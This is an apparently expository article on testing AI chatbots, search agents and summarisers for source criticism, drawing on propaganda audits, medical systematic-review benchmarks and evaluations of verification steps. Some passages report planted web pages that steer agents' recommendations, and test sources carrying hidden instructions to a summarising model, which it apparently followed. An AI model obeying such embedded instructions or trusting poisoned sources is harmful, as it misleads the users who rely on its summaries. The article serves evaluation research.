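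Shah and Ozgur suspect that the false article in the artificial web was so effective because agents treat the top result as the best evidence, but they tested only that position. In extra tests on Gemini 3 Flash, moving the planted pages up or down the results made no significant difference, nor did repeating the same source. The planted recommendation succeeded more often when more sources that appeared to be separate agreed on it. If the same holds for GPT-5, a persuasive article lower in the results would have done similar harm.

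A further comparison shows why a test needs harmless cases. Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With no planted pages, Sonnet wrongly denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was genuine in eight of ten cases, while GPT-5.4 mini gave useful answers in all ten. When the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, Sonnet rejected it every time and GPT-5.4 mini accepted it every time. Testing only the planted cases would have given Sonnet a perfect score and missed its mistaken doubts about real software.

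### Foreign propaganda and live products

People mostly use finished products, which come with their own search engines, instructions and filters. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a site in Kyiv that Russia had shelled.

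In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. NPR checked whether each chatbot answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that met all three criteria as debunkings, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

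*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time and failed completely in 12 of 180 answers (7%). A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood, which happened on 18 of 120 pages (15%).

That comparison uses a lenient standard for both chatbots and search pages. A search page passes if one relevant link avoids repeating the falsehood, even if the other nine repeat it, and the 12 chatbot failures exclude muddled answers, which NPR otherwise counted as failures. Including them would raise the chatbots' rate to about 25%, but search pages have no comparable category. The difference between 7% and 15% would be fairly unlikely by chance if all 300 results were independent (p is about 0.02), but they concern only 15 stories, so the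 evidence is weaker than that p-value implies.

The summaries that search engines print above their links did worse than the links. NPR collected 62 of these summaries. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, so an average for "AI summaries" describes neither product. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

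Some answers contained source criticism. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts, not from audited data. Other answers misidentified the source. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. A system that trusts *Le Point* and distrusts propaganda sites would still accept the story unless it checked that the magazine had published it.

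The good results don't extend to every product or language. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time in a NewsGuard audit that August. NPR asked all its questions in English, but when NewsGuard asked DeepSeek about the petition in Mandarin, the chatbot cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

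Chatbots' results also change over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* described an earlier period in which chatbots had become more willing to answer questions about the news and, as a result, repeated more falsehoods from unreliable sites.

### Retracted papers

A retracted paper is one that a journal has withdrawn after publication, often because the data are wrong or invented. Its text may look no different, so a system that summarises research needs information about the retraction.

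Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models without web access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. All had been withdrawn at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given each paper's title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

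The models raised only 28 false alarms when shown the titles and abstracts of 34,070 other papers. Still, GPT OSS had a balanced accuracy of about 59%, not far above guessing. All three models recognised the same 14 papers, when fewer than one such agreement would be expected by chance, so they had evidently learned about a few famous cases. Even when they recognised a paper, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. Gemma, for example, attributed one retraction to fabricated data, while the journal's notice referred to how the paper described its materials, measurements and data processing.

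The models couldn't reliably judge the research itself instead. When Thelwall asked them whether ordinary published papers contained clear errors of method, they reported errors in 58% to almost 100% of the papers, depending on the model and the journal. He checked some of the reported errors by hand and found that many were wrong or trivial.

An abstract doesn't show that a journal later retracted the paper, so this test measures whether the models remember the retraction, and the results don't apply to a system that looks the paper up. Three papers in the large set had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and models given the full text noticed the retraction in eight of nine cases. A more useful experiment would give a search agent several studies of the insomnia drug and put the retraction notice for one of them elsewhere in the search results. The evaluator could then see whether the agent finds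 the notice and, if so, whether it changes its estimate.

### Why the results differ

The chatbots in NPR's test failed completely in 7% of answers, while GPT-5 answered more than 80% of questions wrongly when the artificial web contained a false article. One likely reason for the difference is that the propaganda in NPR's test was already known. NewsGuard's researchers had checked all 15 stories, and other fact-checkers had probably written about many of them. A chatbot could find a fact-check and repeat its conclusion, or recognise the kind of story from training. In the artificial web, nobody had exposed the false article, so an agent had to compare the sources itself.

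Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues supports this explanation. According to Abu-Fadel, they found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of those that none had covered. Fact-checkers don't choose stories at random, so part of the difference may come from the stories themselves. NPR reports that AI tools in Wack's research also gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce. That fits the SMeL Test, where models relied most on a bad source when it was the only one.

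It can't be the whole explanation, because too much else differs between the two tests. NPR tested products from July 2026, while Shah and Ozgur tested older models with a plain search tool. The 7% also leaves out muddled answers, while the figure for the artificial web includes every answer that wasn't correct. To isolate the effect, an evaluator could ask the same chatbots about new false stories on the day the stories appear, and again after fact-checkers have covered some of them. If the chatbots do much better the second time, but only on the stories that have been checked, they are relying largely on other people's source criticism. That is sensible, but it offers little protection in the first few days after a story appears.

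### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to contain clues that a careful reader could use to recognise unreliable sources. Before running any model, someone who doesn't know the answers should try every question and write down what settled it. If nothing did, the question should be removed. The clues should also vary, so that no simple rule such as "believe the majority" always works.

For the insomnia case, the evaluator could invent a trial of a new drug and build a small web around it. The journal article, the trial's entry in a public registry and two independent news reports all give a gain of 9 minutes. Four versions of this web would then test different habits:

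| Version | What the evaluator adds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 minutes |
| False claim | A blog gives 19 minutes and cites a report that nobody can find | 9 minutes |
| Copies | The same blog, and five sites that reprint it | 9 minutes |
| Correction | The journal corrects its figure to 6 minutes, but the older pages still give 9 | 6 minutes |

An agent that believes whatever it reads first may fail on the false claim. One that accepts whichever claim appears on the most pages will fail on the copies and on the correction, and one that rejects every dissenting source will fail only on the correction. An answer that mentions the blog's figure of 19 minutes and explains why it is wrong should get full credit.

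People in the human baseline should have the same search tool and warnings as the models, and different people should answer each version so that nobody has seen the answer before. If people scored 93% on 200 answers, each from a different person, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. If people did badly on one version, the evaluator should fix its clues before treating errors on it as failures of the models.

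## Comparing machine synthesis with expert reviews of the same studies

Most of the tests of source criticism so far use invented sources or planted flaws, so the evaluator knows the right answer in advance. Real medical questions have no answer key, and the closest substitute is a systematic review, in which experts gather the studies on a question and draw a conclusion using a method they chose beforehand. An evaluator can give a model the same studies and compare its conclusion with the experts' conclusion.

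### What reviewers do with the studies

A review team first decides which patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes to consider, then searches for studies and discards those that don't fit. It rates each remaining study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the people who assessed the patients knew who had received the drug. If the studies are similar enough, the team pools their numbers in a meta-analysis. Finally, it grades the certainty of the evidence as a whole, usually on the GRADE scale, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses levels for risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, a poor match with the question, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

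Most of the benchmarks below use reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation. A traditional review takes about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks, according to *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a system for automating such reviews.

None of the studies contains the pooled number or the grade of certainty, so a system that only recombined sentences from them could not produce either.

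### Two inconclusive trials with a clear joint result

Suppose Source A did not exist and the insomnia drug had instead been tested in two smaller trials, both well run and with a placebo group.

| | Minutes gained | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial C | 9 | −1 to 19 | 59% |
| Trial D | 11 | −1 to 23 | 41% |
| Pooled | 9.8 | 2.1 to 17.5 | |

Both trials' intervals include zero, so each abstract would probably report "no significant difference". The intervals extend 10 and 12 minutes to each side. Weighting by the inverse of the squared standard error therefore gives weights in the ratio 1/10² to 1/12², or 59 to 41. The pooled interval extends

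1/√(1/10² + 1/12²) ≈ 7.7 minutes

to each side of 9.8, which excludes zero. Someone who counts verdicts gets two votes for "no difference", but the two trials together are fairly good evidence that the drug works. A system that condenses each trial to its verdict before combining them has thrown away the numbers it needs.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders, which compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival, but their pooled results showed 21% better survival with continuous compressions (a risk ratio of 1.21, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.46). A language model given the three trials answered "no difference".

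Pooling reduces only the effect of chance. If both insomnia trials had lacked a placebo group, pooling them would have produced a narrower interval around a misleading estimate.

### Do summaries follow the balance of the evidence?

DeYoung and colleagues found that summarisers were too sensitive to the order of their sources. They also tested whether a summary's overall message matches the combined message of its inputs, which requires turning a text into a number. For films, they used a small model to score the sentiment of each summary and compared the score with the share of critics who liked the film. For medical trials, they used a classifier called RobotReviewer to determine whether each summary reported a significant effect, and compared the result with the p-value of the Cochrane meta-analysis.

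On films, the correlation was 0.84 for summaries written by people, 0.90 for GPT-4 and at most 0.79 for the other systems. The medical results are much harder to interpret because the measuring tool was weak. RobotReviewer's verdicts on the experts' own summaries matched the meta-analyses in 68.6% of cases. About 68.6% of those meta-analyses had found no significant effect, so a program that always answered "not significant" would have scored the same. GPT-4's score of 64.0% is therefore little evidence of how well it performed. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the experts (0.63 against 0.58) on a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight.

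The researchers also changed the balance of the inputs. They deleted a film's positive reviews in steps of a tenth, then did the same with the negative ones. A good summary's sentiment should change with the balance of reviews, but most systems' summaries barely changed until the balance had shifted a long way. GPT-4's correlation was only 0.68 in this test. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries in training, which would help with the real set of reviews and hurt with an altered one.

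Their remedy was to generate several varied summaries and keep the one closest to the expected overall result, or to publish nothing if none was close. This worked well for films, but for trials the "expected result" was the one found in most of the individual studies. For Trials C and D, the remedy would select the summary with the wrong conclusion.

### MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues used closed questions to avoid having to score free text. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question is about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Three annotators based the questions on findings in the reviews' abstracts and traced the studies behind each finding. They kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis provided usable numbers.

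The model reads those studies without the review, explains its reasoning and picks one of five answers:

- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect (the reviewers analysed data but could not reach a conclusion)
- insufficient data (the studies had too little to analyse)

Of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. The published accuracies are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 questions rather than 284. Models that reason before answering did not consistently do better, and extra training on medical text usually made results worse. Size helped little beyond 70 billion parameters.

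Three clinicians who had no part in the project answered 20 questions each from the same material, taking about 10 minutes per question. They scored between 65% and 75%, with an average of 72%. Twenty questions are too few to establish that clinicians beat DeepSeek V3, since chance could easily produce a gap of 9 points. There is better evidence of a real gap in the questions they missed. The three clinicians never all missed the same question, while every model missed the same 53 questions in the benchmark. If the clinicians' questions were typical, about four of them were among those 53.

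Models were most accurate when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and least accurate when it was "uncertain effect". Even the better models seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often answered "no difference" instead. Accuracy also rose with the certainty reviewers assigned to the evidence and with agreement between the sources. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study on its own supported the review's answer, and 41.21% of the time when none did.

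Polzak and colleagues then prompted the models to act as Cochrane authors, note each study's design and population, grade its level of evidence, and answer from those notes. The link between accuracy and certainty remained. Some of the weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by almost 20%. The researchers conclude that all the models show "a lack of scientific skepticism toward low-quality findings".

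### Do the models lack scepticism?

The comparison of 92% with 41% only weakly supports that conclusion, because the measure of agreement between sources relied on DeepSeek V3's own answers. A study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3, shown only that study, gave the review's answer. For a question with a single source, this repeats the same test, so "agreement" largely means that the model answered the question correctly. Two clinicians who repeated the exercise matched the model's scoring 74% of the time.

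Questions on which no single source agrees with the expert review are also hard for different reasons. Trials C and D would fall into this group, since neither alone gives the right answer. A model that gets such a question wrong may be sceptical enough but unable to pool results. The group also includes questions where one poorly run trial reports a clear benefit and the reviewers call the effect uncertain. In that case, a wrong answer does suggest that the model trusted the trial too readily.

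The answer key has a related problem. The annotators labelled a finding "lower" if the reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" something, which is Cochrane's wording for low-certainty evidence. A cautious answer of "uncertain effect" would be marked wrong. The label "no difference" also covers findings that the reviewers described as showing "no significant difference", which can mean only that there was too little data. When a model confuses "no difference" with "uncertain effect", the disagreement is therefore sometimes about wording.

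The models also had less to read than the reviewers. They received the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and a reader can rarely tell from an abstract that half the outcome data are missing. The missing text probably explains only part of the failure, because the best models usually lost only a few points when they received abstracts instead of the available full articles.

The special prompt forced the model to answer from its own notes, which may have left out the figures. Its scale ranks studies mainly by their design, so it would not flag an unblinded assessor or missing test results. Nobody measured how the clinicians' accuracy changed with the certainty of the evidence. The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.43), and they might well have struggled with the same questions.

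### Errors of arithmetic and errors of judgement

The individual answers are more informative than the averages. These eight answers come from the paper, and DeepSeek V3 generated six of them. The researchers picked them as illustrations, so the selection doesn't show how common each error is.

| Question | Review | Model | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after bystander CPR | Higher | No difference | Three inconclusive trials, not pooled |
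| Fluid-filled cysts with surgical drainage | No difference | Uncertain | Two conflicting trials, not pooled |
| Fatigue in Parkinson's disease on methylphenidate | No difference | Lower | Each group compared only with its own starting point |
| COVID infections with daily testing at school | Uncertain | No difference | Missing tests and a wide interval ignored |
| An immune complication of early HIV treatment | Uncertain | Higher | Few events and unblinded assessors ignored |
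| Strokes after closing a hole in the heart | No difference | Uncertain | Too much weight on a secondary analysis |
| Cholera after two vaccine doses or placebo | Lower | Higher | Two doses compared with three |
| Newborn deaths with antiseptic cord care | Lower | Lower | Asterisks around the answer, so no point |

The first two are arithmetic errors. The school and HIV cases show what the researchers mean by a lack of scepticism. The school case is the stronger example because the model had the full article. Tests were available for only 76% of control schools and 83% of the others, and the model's answer omitted both figures. In the stroke case, the model's answer was too sceptical.

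The methylphenidate case shows why statistical knowledge and judgement are hard to separate. The study reported a significant improvement with the drug and a non-significant one with placebo. These results don't establish that the drug group improved more than the placebo group, which requires comparing the two directly. A reader needs judgement to look for this flaw and statistical knowledge to recognise it.

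An evaluator can separate the causes of wrong answers by asking each question in three forms. The first gives the model only the studies, the second adds a pooled estimate calculated by a program, and the third also adds the reviewers' risk-of-bias ratings. If a wrong answer becomes right with the pooled estimate, the problem was the arithmetic. If it becomes right only with the ratings, the model had failed to find the flaws in the studies. If it stays wrong, the model can't turn known flaws into a suitably cautious conclusion. Pradhan and Goley found this weakness when models noticed an impossible interval and used the figure anyway.

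### Newer agents and newer reviews

MedEvidence did not test any models released in 2026. Later benchmarks include them, but most also require the agent to find the studies, so a wrong conclusion may result from a poor search.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents against 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. Each agent searched the web and wrote a paragraph. Language models then split the paragraph and the reviewers' conclusion into claims and compared them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the review supports, reduced in proportion to the share that the review contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' claims that the agent covers, and F1 combines the two.

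An agent that can find the review may copy it, so the researchers also tested agents in a "clean room" that blocks Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.51 without the block and 0.34 with it. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 in the clean room. The reviewers' own conclusion scores 0.95, but a second team of experts would score lower. A true statement counts against precision if the review doesn't contain it, and two doctors who labelled the same claims for precision agreed on only 69% of them.

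Between 45 and 84% of the conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. The researchers read 20 agent logs and found that the synthesis itself was at fault in 18. Some agents expressed confidence in evidence that the reviewers called very uncertain, and some gave effect sizes that did not appear in any source they had retrieved.

Finished products also did poorly. Google's AI Overviews contradicted the review in 56% of answers, and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, did so in 51%. Jung and colleagues again blame synthesis, because the reviews were freely findable. But the systems may not have read every review they could have found.

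*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight agents on 65 questions from reviews published between July and October 2026. The agents searched medical databases, and a model judge scored their answers for direction, size, certainty, harms and citations. When an agent had read the review, 2.3% of answers failed, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. Physicians have not yet checked the scoring rules or the grades.

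In the same test, agents worded 18% of their answers more strongly than the certainty of the evidence allowed, even when they had the review. For instance, they stated that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was low-certainty. Most of these answers also named an acceptable GRADE level, so the agents could report the reviewers' doubt and still overstate the finding.

When Gumus hid the review and all other Cochrane reviews, the agents sometimes understated the certainty of the evidence and sometimes overstated it. Among 17 failed answers that an AI coder examined, 10 understated it and 2 overstated it. Among 11 passing answers, 1 understated it and 7 overstated it. In total, 11 answers were too cautious and 9 too confident, in a sample chosen to include many low scores. A general lack of scepticism doesn't fit this pattern. Some of the caution may come from not pooling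 the trials, which leaves an agent with less reason to be certain. The agents also had a search limit, and 43 of 160 attempts ended without an answer. Doubling the limit raised two agents' scores by about 0.29 on the affected questions, so the low scores in this condition partly reflect when an agent stops searching.

In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) evaluated how well systems find studies separately from how well they use them. They tested systems on 86 meta-analyses from Nature group journals, with a shared collection of 140,585 articles. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 matched the direction of the experts' conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) in 51 to 62% of cases. Better retrieval did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the experts in 59% of cases with the weakest search method and 51% with the strongest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

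The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 only the studies that the experts had included, and its reports listed 48% of them. A report may draw on a study without listing it, but omitting a study can change the answer. For example, dropping either of the two insomnia trials would make the result inconclusive.

### Systems that automate the whole review

The most favourable results come from systems that divide the review into narrow tasks. The conference abstract *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that one such system, otto-SR, identified 96.7% of the eligible articles in a screening test, while pairs of graduate-level researchers identified 81.7%. The system and the researchers correctly rejected ineligible articles at almost the same rate. Otto-SR extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the researchers, and it repeated and updated 12 Cochrane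 reviews in two days.

The preprint, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports very close agreement on the risk of bias in randomised trials (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect). For the updated Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had 64. After two people had checked its output, the pooled result became significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Those three changes are therefore the joint work of the system and its human reviewers.

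*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of research on microbes and cancer, found that GPT-5 models were also indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence with a structured form. The models still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions. These results suggest that models have at least some ability to judge evidence. They also fit the earlier finding that a checklist helps, since a risk-of-bias form lists each possible flaw.

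Good performance on the separate steps does not guarantee the right conclusion. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system carry out a meta-analysis of whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages. Language models chose the studies and extracted the figures, and ordinary code pooled them. The system's estimate was an advantage of 0.143 standard deviations (interval 0.059 to 0.226), while an expert meta-analysis had found 0.020.

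The researchers call the two results similar because they differ by less than 0.20. By convention, 0.20 is the size of a small effect, so a system could report a small effect where the experts found none and its result would still count as similar. A reader would conclude from the first result that the models have an edge, and from the second that they have practically none.

The machine synthesis and the expert review probably disagreed because they used different studies and figures, not because of the pooling code. The system missed two of the experts' seven studies and included one that the expert review's lead author considered irrelevant. For the seven effect sizes that both analyses contained, its figures correlated with the experts' at only 0.69. Its question was also broader, since it allowed comparisons with any message that a language model had not written.

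## Combining the tests and judging whether a checking step helps

A hospital choosing a summariser needs several of these tests, run on requests from its own staff. For example, a hypothetical assistant for questions about sleep treatments summarises single papers and answers questions such as "Does this drug work?" from up to ten papers, with citations. Its developers want to add a second pass, in which another model checks each claim in the draft and rewrites the ones it rejects. The evaluator has to find out how good the product is and whether the second pass improves it.

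### Assembling the evaluation

The evaluator first draws a random sample of real requests from the product's logs, or from a short pilot if the product is new. Two people then sort the sample into requests for a report on one paper, which require faithfulness, and requests for a judgement, which also require weighing the papers.

Few real requests involve a study with a known flaw, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing about source criticism from a random sample. The evaluator has to add flawed studies to the test and report those results separately, because users would rarely encounter such cases. Rare but dangerous requests, such as questions about doses for children, also need their own sample.

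Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, gives a reason for scoring faithfulness and factual correctness separately. If a passage names the previous holder of an office and the question is who holds it today, copying that name is faithful to the passage but false. Giving the current holder's name is correct, but the passage doesn't support it, so no single score can reward both answers.

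### The score sheet

This invented sheet covers 600 summaries, 200 questions and 100 planted cases. Each planted case includes a flawed and a sound version of the same study. The product received the same inputs with and without the second pass, and the citation scores cover only the questions it answered both times.

| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting: 600 summaries** | | |
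| No unsupported claim | 90% | 93% |
| Every essential point present | 92% | 88% |
| **Judging: 200 questions** | | |
| Question answered | 99% | 94% |
| Citation recall | 88% | 93% |
| Citation precision | 85% | 91% |
| **Judging: 100 planted cases** | | |
| Gives the flawed study little or no weight | 60% | 85% |
| Gives the sound version full weight | 90% | 62% |
| **Cost and time per request** | 2 cents, 9 seconds | 5 cents, 40 seconds |

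The check reduced the share of summaries with an unsupported claim from 10% to 7%. But more summaries now lack an essential point, probably because the check deletes claims it can't confirm. The product also declines to answer more questions.

The planted cases are the most revealing. They show that the check made the product reject more studies overall, but did not make it better at telling sound studies from flawed ones. With the check, the product set aside 85% of the flawed studies instead of 60%, but it also used far fewer of the sound ones. Without the check, it relied on 90% of the sound studies and 40% of the flawed ones, a gap of 50 points. With the check, it relied on 62% and 15%, a gap of 47 points.

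The mean of the seven percentages is 86% without the check and 87% with it, which makes the two versions look the same. Without the row on sound studies, the mean would rise from 86% to 91%. *FactReview* (2026) reports a real case of this trade-off in a system that checks the claims in research papers. Removing one of the system's checks raised false support from 6.8% to 12.7%, but also raised coverage to 80.2%. A hospital should therefore set a minimum for each row before anyone sees the results. If it had required 90% of summaries to include every essential point, this second pass would have failed.

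### How many summaries the comparison needs

Suppose the two versions summarise different papers, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. They correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of summaries per version is

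n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.07, this is 7.85 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or about 1,350 summaries per version. A test with 100 summaries per version would detect the improvement only about 12% of the time.

Giving both versions the same papers usually cuts the number a lot, because only summaries whose verdict changes affect the comparison. If the check repairs a share b of all summaries and spoils a share c, the number of papers is

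n = 7.85 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If the check repairs 5% of summaries and spoils 2%, the evaluator needs about 600 papers, as on the score sheet, where the check repaired 30 summaries and spoiled 12. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the check spoiled none, 250 papers would be enough. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the evaluator would again need 1,350 papers, which is still half as many as two separate samples would require.

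A checking step leaves many draft summaries unchanged, and an unchanged summary has the same verdict before and after. Annotators can therefore measure the change in error rate by labeling only the summaries that the step changed, without knowing which version is which. To estimate the error rates themselves, they also need to label a sample of the unchanged summaries.

Scoring summaries with an automatic checker makes the two versions harder to compare. If the checker catches 80% of faulty summaries and passes 95% of sound ones, true fault rates of 10% and 7% would be measured as 12.5% and 10.25%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 3,100 summaries per version when the two versions summarize different papers. The evaluator also shouldn't score the product with the same model that runs its checking step, since the product has already rewritten whatever that model rejected.

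An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring tasks that the system doesn't finish. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) tested its agent without the verifier, and only 68 of 100 tasks produced a report. The paper scored citations in those 68 reports only. The finished tasks were probably easier, so the comparison may understate how much the verifier helped.

### What second passes do in practice

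In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited by hand a second pass that checked and corrected a model's answers. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1 mini split the answers into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answers up to three times to fix rejected claims. Each question was run three times with each of four methods of retrieving passages, for a total of 1,920 runs at about 1.7 cents each.

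In the first round the checker rejected claims 606 times, and only 284 of those rejections (47%) concerned real errors. In 235 cases the rejected claim agreed with the guideline. Most of the others were correct by another source or followed a different edition. False rejections did damage because the rewriting model then tried to fix correct claims. After grouping repeats of the same claim, the audit found 75 correct claims that the checker had rejected, and 15 of them ended up wrong. Of 59 real errors, 38 were eventually corrected.

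The paper reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, and describes this as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude. But that figure includes only errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five that were wrong. After weighting, that gives an error rate of 3.2% among accepted claims (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 wrong claims, more than the checker caught. If the rewriting left those claims alone, as instructed, the total fell from about 740 errors to about 500, a reduction of about a third. Because the interval is wide, the reduction could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. The checking step is still worthwhile at a cost of 1.7 cents.

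The audit also suggests sending a human reviewer the accepted claims that a second model flags. The second model flagged 11 of the 100 accepted claims, and 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested a more cautious second pass on 100 news summaries, 57 of which had a planted error. Two models checked each claim against the article, Wikipedia and web results, which took about a minute per summary. The second pass left the 43 faithful summaries unchanged. The flawed ones hardly improved, averaging 69 out of 100 for factuality instead of 67.

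A checking step that seldom edits anything can easily leave good summaries intact, and this one made no edits at all when a different model did the rewriting. Xie and Ni emphasise that their method scored 82 overall and an earlier one 60, but their table shows that leaving the summaries unedited scored 81.

Checking seems to help more when a rejection sends the system back to look for evidence. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent in which a separate model compares each intermediate finding with its cited passages before the agent builds on it. The agent answered 73.3% of 150 difficult search questions correctly, 16 percentage points more than without these checks. Of 101 findings that passed after an earlier rejection, 77 had a new answer or new sources.

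The checks also gave the agent up to five more attempts at each finding, so some of the gain may come from extra work rather than from checking. The cleanest control would give the unchecked agent the same budget. Turali and colleagues did something close to this with a rival agent, which scored 57.3% on its own. When they ran it eight times per question and took the most common answer, it used slightly more computation than their agent and scored 64.7%. The extra computation closed a little under half the gap between the two agents.

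Extra model calls that add no new evidence have usually brought little or no improvement. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes and answers its own verification questions. On chemistry and materials questions, the method took four calls per answer and did not improve accuracy. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a model that checked its own candidate answers used 33 to 64% more tokens for no gain. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that citation checkers working as agents cost two to five times as much as a single call, without proportional gains.

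### Weighting sources by how well they agree

A checking step can also examine the sources instead of the draft. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, filter out unreliable sources before the model writes its final summary, without knowing which claims are true. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, has four steps:

1. Split the sources at random into two groups.
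2. Summarise each group and break the summary into claims.
3. Record whether each source in the *other* group supports, contradicts or ignores each claim, so that no source influences the claims used to judge it.
4. Score every source, drop those below a cut-off, and summarise the rest.

The score compares a source with each of the others:

score = (how often the two agree on the same claim) − (how often their stances match on different claims)

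The subtraction removes credit for agreement that doesn't depend on the content of the claims. Two sources that contradict everything agree on every claim, but their stances also match across different claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose that 80% of the claims are true, and two careful sources support the true ones and contradict the rest. They also agree on every claim, but their stances on two different claims match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so they score 0.32. Under the paper's assumptions, a source gets the highest expected score by checking its facts and reporting them honestly, which would give authors who want to appear in the summary a reason to do both.

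For each test question, Jiang and colleagues generated seven sources. Four were faithful paraphrases of a reference passage and one was a short correct answer. The other two gave a false answer, and one of these also contained hidden instructions to the summarising model. The table shows how often the final summary answered correctly on two sets of questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
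|---|---|---|
| Summarise all sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Tell the model to keep majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Keep only claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Filter sources by score | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These large gains cost about 7 cents per question. The method still answered 74.2% of questions correctly when a bloc of four sources contradicted everything, compared with 9.5% for scoring sources by agreement with the majority.

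The starting accuracy is suspiciously low, though. Five of the seven sources were right, yet the plain summary was usually wrong, which suggests that the small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was following the hidden instructions in one source. Much of the gain may come from removing that source. A small test with real web pages supports this. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, but the source that was deceptive without hidden instructions scored 0.047 on average, almost the same as the lowest-scoring truthful source (0.049). Only the source with hidden instructions scored much lower, at 0.021.

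#### When sources copy one another

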